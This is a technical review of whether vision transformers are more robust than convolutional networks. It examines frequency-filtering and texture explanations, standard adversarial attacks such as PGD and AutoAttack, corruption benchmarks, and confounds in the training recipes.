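# Frequency and texture explanations for the claimed robustness of vision transformers over convolutional networks

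## Vision transformers, convolutional networks and the ways robustness is measured

An image classifier takes an image and returns a label, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". For most of the 2010s, the usual classifier was the convolutional network (CNN), which slides small learned filters across the image. The vision transformer (ViT), introduced in 2020, cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another by self-attention, a mechanism from language models. The two families reach similar accuracy on ordinary photographs. Robustness is how much of that accuracy remains when the images change. Adversarial robustness is accuracy on images deliberately altered, within a fixed limit, to cause errors. Out-of-distribution robustness is accuracy on images that differ from the training images but that no attacker has altered, such as blurred photographs, drawings, or objects in unusual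 settings.

In 2021 several groups reported that ViTs are the more robust family in both senses, and they offered two explanations. The frequency explanation relies on the distinction between an image's high spatial frequencies, which carry fine detail, and its low ones, which carry coarse layout. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* that ViTs learn fewer high-frequency features, which leaves an attacker less to exploit. According to the texture explanation, ViTs rely less than CNNs on surface pattern and more on outline, so they should suffer less when noise or a change of style disrupts that pattern. Both explanations credit the architecture, but Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that the studies had compared networks that differed in size and training.

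### How a residual network works

The standard CNN in these comparisons is the ResNet, introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). Its basic part is the convolutional filter, a small grid of learned weights, commonly 3×3. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products to map where the filter's pattern occurs in the image. A layer has many filters, so it produces many maps, called channels.

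ResNet-50, the version with 50 weighted layers, takes a 224×224-pixel image. Its stem (the first layers, which turn pixels into features) has 64 filters of size 7×7 that move two pixels at a time, and then a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each 3×3 neighbourhood and halves the resolution again. That leaves maps of 56×56. Four stages follow, with 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks, and the side of the maps goes from 56 to 28, 14 and 7 while the output channels grow from 256 to 2,048. Each block has a 1×1 convolution that narrows the channels, a 3×3 convolution that combines neighbouring positions, and another 1×1 convolution that widens the channels again. Batch normalisation rescales the values along the way, and an activation function called ReLU sets negative ones to zero. The block then adds its own input to the result:

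$$y = F(x) + x$$

Here *F* stands for the three convolutions, which only have to learn a correction to *x*. Kaiming He and colleagues added this shortcut because very deep networks trained badly without it. Their 34-layer network made more errors than their 18-layer one without the shortcut, and fewer with it. After the last stage, ResNet-50 averages each of the 2,048 maps down to one number, and a final layer turns those numbers into scores for 1,000 classes.

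Each early unit in a convolutional network (CNN) covers only a few pixels, and units in later layers cover progressively more of the image, up to the whole object. This is one reason people expected CNNs to rely on local texture.

### How a vision transformer works

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied a language transformer to images with as few changes as possible. With patches of 16×16 pixels, a 224×224 image becomes 14×14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16×16×3 = 768 colour values, which a single learned linear map turns into a vector, or token. This use of non-overlapping patches is called a patch stem, whereas a convolutional stem first passes the pixels through several small overlapping filters. The network adds a learned position vector to every token, because the tokens otherwise don't encode where their patches came from, and puts one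 extra "class" token in front.

The tokens then go through a series of identical layers, twelve of them in the Base size. The first half of a layer is self-attention. From every token the layer computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, and combines them like this:

$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{q k^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = A v$$

The product of one token's query with another token's key scores how relevant the second token is to the first. Dividing by the square root of the key length *D<sub>h</sub>* keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax function turns them into positive weights that sum to one. Each token's new content is a weighted average of the values of all tokens, near or far. Each layer runs several of these attention "heads" in parallel, twelve in the Base size. The second half of the layer is a feed-forward network of two linear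 steps with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, between them. It processes each token separately, so only attention moves information between patches. Both halves have a shortcut like the ResNet's. At the end, the classifier takes the class token as input.

Every layer of a CNN has built-in locality and translation equivariance (when a pattern shifts in the image, it shifts in the feature maps as well). A ViT has to learn almost all spatial relations from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that in a trained ViT, some heads in the lowest layers already attend to most of the image, while others stay local.

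Names such as ViT-B/16 give the size (Small, Base, Large) and the patch side. ViT-B has about 86 million parameters against roughly 25 million for ResNet-50. Three relatives recur in the comparisons:

- DeiT is the ViT architecture with a new training recipe, which Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, worked out so that it could learn from the ImageNet photographs alone; its Small version, DeiT-S, has 22 million parameters and is the natural match for ResNet-50.
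- Swin, by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Swin Transformer*, is a transformer laid out like a CNN, with 4×4 patches, four stages of shrinking resolution, and attention only inside windows of 7×7 patches that shift from one layer to the next.
- ConvNeXt is a CNN that Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, reached by changing a ResNet step by step towards Swin's design, patch stem included, while keeping attention out.

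### What goes into a training recipe

The same architecture can produce quite different classifiers depending on its training recipe, which includes the data, any pretraining on a larger dataset, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the length of training, the image augmentation and the regularisation used to limit overfitting. The usual training set is ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. He and colleagues described a recipe for training ResNets on it in 2015, and Touvron and colleagues described a very different one for DeiT in 2020.

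| Ingredient | ResNet, 2015 | DeiT-B, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | SGD with momentum | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.1, divided by 10 when the error stops falling | 0.001 after warm-up, then a smooth cosine decay |
| Length | up to 600,000 steps of 256 images, about 120 passes over the data | 300 passes |
| Augmentation | random crops, mirror images, colour changes | RandAugment, Mixup, CutMix, random erasing, repeated augmentation |
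| Regularisation | weight decay 0.0001 | weight decay 0.05, label smoothing, stochastic depth |

SGD uses one learning rate for all weights, whereas AdamW adapts the step for each weight. RandAugment applies randomly chosen distortions, such as rotation or contrast changes. Mixup blends two whole images and their labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. Random erasing covers a rectangle of the image, and stochastic depth skips randomly chosen layers during training.

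Early ViTs needed more training data and regularisation than ResNets because they start with fewer assumptions about images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained both families on random subsets of JFT, Google's in-house collection of 303 million images. ViT-B/32 did much worse than ResNet-50, which runs at about the same speed, when trained on 9 million images, but better when trained on 90 million or more. When trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularisation, their ViTs scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. To close this gap, they pretrained on ImageNet-21k (14 million images) or JFT, so the first widely used ViTs had been pretrained on these larger datasets.

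Touvron and colleagues got the variety from augmentation instead. At 384×384 resolution, with no data beyond ImageNet, DeiT-B reached 83.1% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for the original ViT-B/16, which has the same architecture. The result was sensitive to the training settings, however. At the lower training resolution, replacing AdamW with SGD reduced DeiT-B's accuracy from 81.8% to 74.5%, and the worst of their augmentation tests reduced it to 75.8%. Two runs that each dropped a single regulariser ended below 5%, possibly because the remaining settings no longer suited them.

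CNNs also benefit from newer training methods. Before changing the architecture to build ConvNeXt, Liu and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with a recipe close to DeiT's and Swin's, for 300 passes over the data instead of the usual 90, and its ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.8%. Comparing a pretrained or heavily augmented ViT with a ResNet-50 trained on the old recipe therefore changes both the architecture and the training. The training recipe is then a confound, a difference other than the one under study that could produce the result.

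### Attacks, radii and adversarial training

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a search problem. The attacker has an image *x*<sub>0</sub> with the correct label *y* and looks for an altered image that makes the classifier's loss *L*, its measure of error, as large as possible:

$$\max_{x^{adv}} L(x^{adv}, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x^{adv} - x_0 \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The attack may change each pixel value by at most ε, the attack radius. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and radius, and it is hard to interpret unless both are given.

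Projected gradient descent (PGD) solves the problem by small steps. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that raises the loss, moves each pixel a small distance α that way, and clips back any pixel that has strayed further than ε from the original:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x_0,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

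FGSM is a single-step version of PGD, and both require full access to the network. PGD also leaves the step size and number of steps to the tester, and a poor choice makes a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) to remove these choices. It combines two versions of PGD that need no tuning and use different loss functions; FAB, which uses a different optimisation; and Square Attack, which only queries the network and needs no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein combined the attacks because they found that some classifiers almost completely defeat one of them, but at least one of the others always worked well.

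Papers give the radius on two scales. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and networks usually receive these values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039. A radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of a level, so saving the attacked picture as an 8-bit file would round every pixel back to its old value. A radius of 4/255, a standard test on ImageNet, is four levels, nearly sixteen times as large. Papers use the smaller radii because networks with ordinary training have almost no accuracy left at 4/255, which would leave nothing to compare.

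To do better at 4/255 a network needs adversarial training, that is, training on attacked images made as it goes along. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast this as robust optimisation, a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

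The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change δ to each training image that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights θ to lower the average loss on those worst cases. Each inner attack step requires another pass through the network, so training takes several times more computation. Bai and colleagues therefore used a single inner step.

In this literature, "robust" can describe an ordinary ViT that keeps some accuracy under adversarial perturbations of a quarter of a grey level, or an adversarially trained ViT that keeps some accuracy under perturbations of four grey levels. These are very different tests, and a result about the first model may not hold for the second.

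### Benchmarks without an attacker

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, published the main test of everyday damage, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, to the ImageNet test images, each at five severities, and the rules forbid training on any of the 75 combinations. Since some corruptions are harder than others, the score divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, the CNN of 2012. With *E<sub>s,c</sub>* for the error rate on corruption *c* at severity *s*, the formula, already present in the earlier version of the work, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), is:

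$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \text{CE}_c$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is lower for better networks, and AlexNet scores 100% by construction. The score depends partly on clean accuracy. Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 43% of clean images and 75% of foggy ones, while network P misclassifies 24% and 45%, and network Q 18% and 42%. On fog, P scores 45/75 = 60% and Q scores 42/75 = 56%, so Q looks more robust, even though fog raises Q's error by 24 points and P's by only 21. A second measure, relative corruption error, subtracts each network's clean error from its corrupted error before dividing by AlexNet's result. On this measure P does better, with 21/32 = 66% against Q's 24/32 = 75%. The choice of measure can therefore change which architecture appears more robust. Hendrycks and Dietterich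 found that relative corruption robustness changed negligibly from AlexNet to ResNet.

*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that research groups have used slightly different processing pipelines for ImageNet-C, so scores from different papers may also differ slightly.

The other common benchmarks report plain accuracy, where higher is better:

- ImageNet-A: real, unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard, with occlusion or fog for instance. Its makers kept images that a ResNet-50 got wrong, which puts that network at a disadvantage from the start.
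- ImageNet-R: renditions of ImageNet classes, such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures.
- ImageNet-Sketch: black-and-white drawings of the ImageNet classes.
- Stylized-ImageNet: ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of artworks, which destroys local texture and keeps the overall shape.

A model's robustness to attacks can differ from its robustness to corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence that attackers had already bypassed still gave substantial robustness to common perturbations.

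### Shape bias

The texture explanation needs a measure of its own, and the usual one comes from cue-conflict images, each of which has the shape of one class and the texture of another, say a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, trace the method to Geirhos and colleagues, who found in 2018 that CNNs lean strongly towards texture where people go by shape. The tester counts how often the network answers with the shape class and how often with the texture class:

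$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape decisions}}{\text{shape decisions} + \text{texture decisions}}$$

Shape bias excludes answers that match neither the shape class nor the texture class, so a network can have a high shape bias and still recognise few shapes. For example, on 1,000 cue-conflict images, one network might give 200 shape answers, 50 texture answers and 750 irrelevant ones. Its shape bias would be 200/250, or 80%, although it recognised the shape in only 20% of the images. Another network might give 500 shape answers, 400 texture answers and 100 irrelevant ones. Its shape bias would be only 56%, although it recognised the shape in half of the images. A high shape bias by itself is therefore no evidence that a network can classify images well when texture is unreliable.

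### Splitting an image into frequency bands

For the frequency explanation, researchers need to separate fine detail from coarse structure. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites each colour channel of a 224×224 image as a sum of 224×224 wave patterns, which range from a uniform tone through broad gradients to patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next. Each pattern has a coefficient that gives its strength in the image. The Fourier transform is similar but uses somewhat different waves. Multiplying each coefficient by the matching entry of a mask *M*, a grid of ones and zeros, keeps some patterns and deletes the rest. The inverse transform (IDCT) then turns the remaining coefficients back into pixels. A low-pass mask leaves a blurred picture, and a high-pass mask leaves edges and fine grain.

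A mask can act on the image itself, which tests what a network needs in order to recognise things. It can also act on the attacker's changes alone, which tests where the harm lies. Shao and colleagues did the latter. They ran PGD, took the difference between the attacked and the original image, filtered that difference and added it back:

$$x_{freq} = \text{IDCT}\big(\text{DCT}(x_{pgd} - x_0) \odot M\big) + x_0$$

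The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The low-pass mask kept a block of 32×32 coefficients, about 2% of the total, and the high-pass mask kept a block of 192×192, about 73%. Neither mask kept the remaining quarter, which represents patterns that are coarse in one direction and fine in the other.

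## The 2021 experiment that filtered attacks by frequency

Shao and colleagues first posted their study in March 2021, five months after the ViT appeared. Their main comparison covered plain ViTs, transformers with some added local structure, and CNNs. It used public checkpoints, which are networks that other groups have already trained and released. A later version of the paper added ConvNeXt-S and MLP-Mixer, a network that keeps the ViT's patches but replaces attention with ordinary feed-forward layers.

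The checkpoints differed in size, pretraining data and training recipe, any of which could explain a difference in robustness. Shao and colleagues defended the choice, and there is a case for it, since most people use released weights and a ViT trained on a 2015 ResNet recipe would be a poor ViT. They looked to the frequency content of the attacks for evidence that the architecture was responsible.

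### The gap under AutoAttack

At a radius of 0.001, a quarter of a grey level, AutoAttack gave these results:

| Network | Type | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | plain ViT | 48.1% |
| ResNet18 | CNN | 14.3% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | CNN, a ResNet-50 variant with grouped filters | 13.2% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | transformer that merges neighbouring tokens in its first layers | 12.9% |
| Swin-S | transformer with windowed attention | 7.9% |

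The plain ViT kept more than three times the accuracy of either ResNet. But two of the transformers did worse than an 18-layer CNN, so self-attention alone can't explain the robustness. Every network failed near a radius of 0.01, so the ranking holds only for changes of at most one or two grey levels.

Shao and colleagues attributed the lower robustness of some transformers to blocks that capture fine local detail, which they said raise ordinary accuracy but reduce robustness. This explanation fits T2T-ViT well but Swin only loosely, since Swin has no convolutional blocks, though it does start from 4×4 patches and attend within small windows. Differences in training could also explain the result. For example, T2T-ViT was designed for training from scratch on ImageNet, whereas the usual plain ViTs were first pretrained on a larger dataset. Shao and colleagues reported that pretraining on larger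 datasets made no significant difference to adversarial robustness, which makes data a less likely cause but doesn't rule out augmentation, regularisation or the optimizer.

Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, ran a similar comparison on other released weights, and their results help separate some of these factors. They attacked pictures from a 2017 adversarial competition with 20 steps of PGD and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of pictures the network gets wrong after the attack, including those it already got wrong before it. They also ran the C&W attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network. The larger that change, measured by its Euclidean length, the more robust the network.

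| Network and training data | Clean ImageNet accuracy | PGD success at 0.3/255 | PGD success at 1/255 | C&W length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k first | 81.4% | 63.6% | 97.5% | 0.468 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 76.7% | 68.3% | 96.8% | 0.408 |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet only | 72.8% | 77.0% | 97.1% | 0.335 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 76.1% | 86.3% | 99.5% | 0.371 |
| ResNet-50, about a billion hashtagged pictures first | 81.2% | 90.2% | 98.4% | 0.380 |

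The fairest comparison here is between ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, because their clean accuracies are within a point of each other. At 0.3/255, close to the radius that Shao and colleagues used, the ViT classifies about 32% of the attacked images correctly and the ResNet about 14%. At 1/255 both classify almost none correctly. The C&W attack needs a perturbation only 10% larger to fool the ViT than to fool the ResNet, and a smaller one to fool the larger ViT-L/16. Extra training data increased the perturbation needed for ViT-B/16 but hardly changed it for ResNet-50, which became less robust to PGD at 0.3/255.

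The same extra data raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 52.0%. The pretrained ViT-B/16 scored 58.9% there with nearly the same clean accuracy. A training recipe can therefore improve corruption robustness without changing adversarial robustness.

Benz and colleagues also tried the Boundary Attack, which sees only the network's predicted label. On 100 images, it needed an average change of length 3.98 to fool ViT-B and 1.74 to fool ResNet-50. A network can look robust merely because its gradients point attacks in poor directions, but ViT-B kept its lead against this attack, which doesn't use gradients. Benz and colleagues were more careful than most about the cause, writing that with public models it is nearly impossible to rule out all factors other than architecture. Even models with the same name can differ. Their ViT-B/16 classified 81.4% of clean images correctly,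 while the ViT-B/16 of Shao and colleagues classified 75.7%.

Besides frequency, Benz and colleagues offered an explanation that doesn't depend on the training data. A CNN recognises a pattern wherever it occurs, so an attacker can plant evidence for the wrong class anywhere in the picture. They trained a tiny CNN, fully connected network and ViT on just two grey pictures, one with a vertical black stripe in the centre and the other with a horizontal one. The C&W attack fooled the CNN with a change of length 12.55, against 25.06 for the fully connected network and 27.82 for the ViT. It added stripes all over the picture for the CNN, but only one in the middle for the fully connected network. With two training pictures this is only an illustration, and Benz and colleagues called the link to real networks vague.

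### Taking a finished attack apart

Shao and colleagues applied their cosine-transform filter to PGD perturbations to find out which part of an attack reduces accuracy most. They used a radius of 0.01, at which the full attack leaves almost no accuracy. They measured accuracy with only the 32×32 low band of the perturbation added to the clean image, and again with only the 192×192 high band. If a network does well with only the low band, the frequencies that the filter removed must have caused most of the harm.

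| Network | Accuracy with only the low band of the attack | Accuracy with only the high band |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 55.8% | 33.4% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 59.0% | 3.3% |
| ViT-B/16-Res | 79.0% | 7.3% |

ViT-B/16-Res is a hybrid that passes the image through convolutional ResNet layers before the transformer. The low-frequency part of the attack left the ViT and the ResNet with roughly equal accuracy. The high-frequency part alone ruined the ResNet's accuracy and did almost as much damage to the hybrid's, while the plain ViT still classified a third of the images correctly.

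Shao and colleagues based their frequency explanation on this contrast between the ViT and the ResNet, and on the hybrid. They argued that convolutional blocks bring back the high-frequency features, so adding them to a ViT should make it more accurate and less robust. The hybrid's 7.3% appears to fit that prediction.

### Where the inference is weak

The high band has 36 times as many coefficients as the low band (36,864 against 1,024). The transform preserves total energy, meaning the sum of the squared pixel changes. If an attack spreads its energy evenly over all the coefficients, the high band therefore keeps 73% of it and the low band 2%, and the high-band perturbation has six times the L2 norm. Any network will therefore tend to look more robust to the low-band perturbation. ViT-B/16, which had a clean accuracy of 75.7%, lost 20 points to the low-band perturbation and 42 points to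 the high-band one, so the low frequencies did far more damage per coefficient.

The experiment's "high-frequency" band is also broad. The 32×32 block contains only patterns that take more than 14 pixels to repeat, about the width of a ViT patch, and the 192×192 block contains patterns that repeat every 14 pixels or less in both directions. *Frequency and Scale Perspectives of Feature Extraction* (2023), which filtered ImageNet pictures for both CNNs and transformers, counted only patterns that repeat every four pixels or less as high frequency. By that standard, much of what Shao and colleagues called high frequency is the middle of the spectrum, so their result doesn't show whether the ResNet is weak against fine grain or medium-sized detail.

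The more serious problem is that PGD optimised the perturbation over the whole spectrum before Shao and colleagues filtered it, so PGD never tuned the remaining part to work by itself. An attacker who knew that only the high band would survive could do more damage by searching within it. The ViT's 33.4% is then closer to an upper bound on its accuracy against high-frequency attacks than to a measurement of it. Shao and colleagues needed to know how much harm each band can do, but the experiment shows only where PGD happened to put the harm for each network.

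The finding is also limited to small perturbations. The networks differed in robustness under AutoAttack at a radius of a quarter of a grey level, and the filtering experiment used a radius of about two and a half levels, both below the standard four levels (4/255). The claim that convolution makes a ViT less robust does not necessarily hold for adversarially trained networks, and later adversarial training experiments showed that a convolutional stem can make a ViT more robust.

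The table's full-pass column reports the unfiltered attack, so it should repeat the PGD results, but its numbers for ConvNeXt-S and MLP-Mixer match the AutoAttack table instead. Perhaps somebody copied two values from the wrong place, which would be harmless. But if the filtered images for those two networks came from AutoAttack, their low-band and high-band scores aren't comparable with the ViT's. This uncertainty is unfortunate for ConvNeXt-S because it is the CNN that most resembles a transformer and would be the best test of whether attention matters.

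The study also includes two versions of ViT-B/16 that differ in training. ViT-SAM was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose near neighbours also give a low loss. It resisted the attacks better than the ordinary version, and a difference in attention can't explain this because the two share an architecture. The pair is only a hint about how much training matters, since two released checkpoints aren't a controlled experiment. Bai, Mei and colleagues later aligned the training of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S and concluded that the two were about equally robust to attacks.

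### Attacks that search in the frequency domain

To get around the order-of-operations problem, one can let the attacker choose frequencies during the search. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, did this. The Fourier transform describes each wave in an image by its magnitude (how strong it is) and its phase (where its crests fall). Their attack can alter either one, or the pixels directly. Leaving out the clipping that keeps values in range, the attacked image is

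$$X' = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big\{(M \otimes \delta_{mag})\, e^{\,j(\phi + \delta_{phase})}\big\} + \delta_{pixel}$$

where *M* and φ are the magnitudes and phases of the original and each δ is a change that the attacker optimises. In the main tests they used one δ at a time. The search minimises

$$\lambda \, L_2(X', X) - \text{CE}(f(X'), y)$$

The first term is the distance from the original picture, and the second rewards the classifier's error. A larger λ keeps the change small. Since changes to phases and to pixels have no common ε, Kim and colleagues compared attacks by the quality of the attacked pictures, measured as peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (higher means less visible damage). They tried eight values of λ to cover a wide range.

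The pixel attack was the strongest against ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, while the phase attack was the strongest against ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 and Swin-B. When the attacks were strong enough to succeed often, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to pixel changes but more vulnerable to changes of magnitude and phase. Above 45 to 50 decibels, where few attacks succeed, the plain ViTs were about as robust as the ResNets to the frequency attacks and more robust to the pixel attack. The ViT's advantage therefore depends on the attacker changing pixels and keeping the damage very small, as in the 2021 tests.

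The experiment supports the frequency explanation's claim that transformers rely more on low frequencies than convolutional networks do. Kim and colleagues found that the phase attack put its distortion in the high frequencies for ResNet-50 and mainly in the low ones for the transformers. Confining the attack to the highest frequency band made it stronger against ResNet-50 and nearly useless against ViT-B. But relying on low frequencies doesn't make a network safer, because it is still vulnerable at those frequencies, where the usual pixel attacks are poor at finding the weakness.

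Against ResNet-50, the search over the whole spectrum did worse than the search over the high band. The whole spectrum includes every attack in the high band, so the optimiser was not finding the strongest attacks, and these figures, like those of Shao and colleagues, are not a worst case. The experiment again used public checkpoints with different training, which can affect a model's vulnerability. The DeiT-S that had learned from a CNN teacher was vulnerable to the pixel attack, like a ResNet, while a DeiT-S without the teacher was more vulnerable to the phase attack, like the other transformers.

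Kim and colleagues combined the Fourier magnitudes of one picture with the phases of another. ViT-B gave the class of the phase picture in 33.9% of cases and ResNet-50 in 2.0%, and both almost never gave the class of the magnitude picture. Phase carries most of a picture's layout, so if a network can classify pictures from phase alone, an attacker can also mislead it by changing the phase.

*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) examined the cosine-transform spectrum of perturbations made by DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small change just large enough to cross the network's decision boundary. The perturbations for ResNet-50 and for BiT, a large pretrained ResNet, clustered around the low frequencies, while those for the ViT spread over the whole spectrum. This is nearly the reverse of what one would expect from Shao and colleagues' account, which places the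 CNN's weakness in the high frequencies. The choice of attack is probably part of the reason. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, which tends to produce a noisy, fine-grained pattern, and DeepFool doesn't have this restriction. If that is right, the high-frequency harm in Shao and colleagues' 2021 table is partly due to PGD.

The most recent of these tests supports Shao and colleagues on which frequencies cause the harm. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, attacked networks on the small-image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with a much larger radius, 8/255. They then passed the attacked images through a low-pass filter and gradually let in higher frequencies. With standard CNNs on CIFAR-10, accuracy was nearly the same on attacked and clean images when only low frequencies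 were present. As higher frequencies were added, accuracy on the attacked images rose to a peak of around 40% and then fell to zero. With ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B, there was a gap of 10 to 20 points between clean and attacked images from the low frequencies onward. They concluded that attacks work through middle and high frequencies on CNNs and through low and middle frequencies on transformers.

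The filter was still applied after the optimisation, and all of these standard networks fell to zero accuracy under the full attack, so which frequencies did the harm made no difference to their robustness. Chen and colleagues also filtered attacks on adversarially trained ResNets, where the low and middle frequencies began to matter, much as they had in the transformers. Adversarial training had changed which frequencies a CNN was vulnerable to without a change in architecture.

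### Filtering the picture instead

A simpler test filters the photographs themselves, without an attack. Shao and colleagues filtered only the perturbation and left the clean picture intact, whereas this filter removes part of what the network may need to recognise the object. Applying the results to adversarial robustness requires assuming that a network that uses a band of frequencies is also easier to fool through that band.

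Benz and colleagues fed low-pass and high-pass versions of their competition pictures to the same checkpoints. They plotted the results as curves without printing the values, but the trends are clear enough. On unfiltered pictures, the ResNet-50 with extra data scored 96.3% and ViT-L/16 scored 89.3%. The ResNet-50 stayed ahead under mild low-pass filtering but fell behind when the filter removed more. Under high-pass filtering, the ViTs' accuracy dropped most steeply. MLP-Mixer, which has patches and no convolutions, behaved more like a CNN. This counts against explaining the ViTs' preference for low frequencies by their patches or lack of convolutions, and makes attention or training the more likely source.

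In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) ran the low-pass test on ImageNet images. They again used public checkpoints from several sources and again reported the results only as a curve. The ResNets did much worse on the filtered images, while the ViTs were "seemingly resilient". The researchers treated the filter as a way to remove texture, so the result fits both the frequency and the texture explanation.

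A second test in the same work makes this harder to interpret. The experimenters used ImageNet's bounding boxes to blank out either the object or its surroundings, then measured top-five accuracy. With only the object visible, ViT-B/16 scored 95.6% and ResNet-50 89.7%. With only the background, the scores were 31.6% and 18.7%. The ViTs did better here too, although blanking out a region isn't a frequency filter. They may be better at classifying incomplete images in general, perhaps because augmentations such as random erasing and CutMix hide parts of the image in training. Only the high-pass test, in which the ViTs did worse, doesn't fit this explanation.

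Both tests compared networks that had been trained differently. Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*, trained ViT-B, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 with the same augmentations and found the same pattern. ViT-B was more accurate than the ResNets on low-pass images and less accurate on high-pass ones, although it had the highest clean accuracy (82.0%, against 79.8% for ResNet-50 and 81.6% for ResNet-101). This is the strongest input-filtering evidence for a real difference between the architectures, though ViT-B has more than three times the parameters of ResNet-50. One proposed reason for the difference is that self-attention averages over tokens and so smooths out fine detail.

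In this experiment, Swin-B did about as well as ViT-B on the low frequencies and better on the high ones. This gives some support to Shao and colleagues, because greater use of fine detail could explain why Swin-S collapsed under AutoAttack. Patch size may be involved, since Swin's patches are only 4 pixels wide. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) found that low-pass filtering raised the shape bias of almost every network tested, including ResNets and ViTs, and that the effect was stronger for transformers with 14-pixel patches than for those with 32-pixel patches. The paper cautiously suggests that small patches push a model towards high-frequency texture.

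Filtering the input images also has a flaw, because the networks were not trained on such images. A drop in accuracy may reflect how unfamiliar the images are as much as the missing information. For this reason, *Frequency and Scale Perspectives of Feature Extraction* then retrained networks from scratch on filtered images. It also found that networks with higher overall accuracy do better on the low and middle bands, so part of a ViT's lead on blurred images may come from its higher overall accuracy.

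How much a ViT relies on fine detail also depends on training choices unrelated to attention. Bai, Yuan and colleagues trained a ViT with one augmentation at a time. Accuracy was 76.7% with plain training, 80.8% with CutMix, 79.9% with Mixup and 78.8% with RandAugment. The three augmentations ranked in the same order on low-pass images and in the reverse order on high-pass images, where RandAugment did best. Distillation from a CNN teacher raised ViT-B from 82.0% to 83.6%, mostly through better use of high frequencies. The checkpoints that Shao and colleagues downloaded differed in these choices.

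## Self-attention as a low-pass filter, and whether that protects a network

The 2021 experiments suggested that ViTs make less use of fine detail than CNNs. Researchers usually explain this by calling self-attention a low-pass filter, which lets slow variation through and weakens fast variation. Using this to explain robustness combines three claims: attention smooths the features inside a network, ViTs therefore rely less on the high frequencies of an image, and this makes them harder to fool. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a network whose attention smooths its features could still use fine detail, and a network that ignores fine detail could still be easy to fool.

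### Why a softmax average smooths

In a picture with four patches in a row, one channel of the value vectors might hold 9, 1, 7 and 3, with a mean of 5. Suppose each patch's attention score is 0.69 for itself and 0 for every other patch. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.4 for the patch itself and 0.2 for each of the other three. The first patch's new value is then 0.4×9 + 0.2×(1+7+3) = 5.8, and the four new values are 5.8, 4.2, 5.4 and 4.6. The mean is still 5, but every patch is now a fifth as far from it. Another identical step gives 5.16, 4.84, 5.08 and 4.92.

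Other scores would give other numbers, but the gap between the largest and smallest values would always narrow, because softmax weights are positive and add up to one. A weighted average with such weights can't go above its largest input or below its smallest. A convolutional filter has no such limit, since its weights can be negative. A filter with the weights −1, 2 and −1 turns the second and third patches, which held 1 and 7, into −14 and 10.

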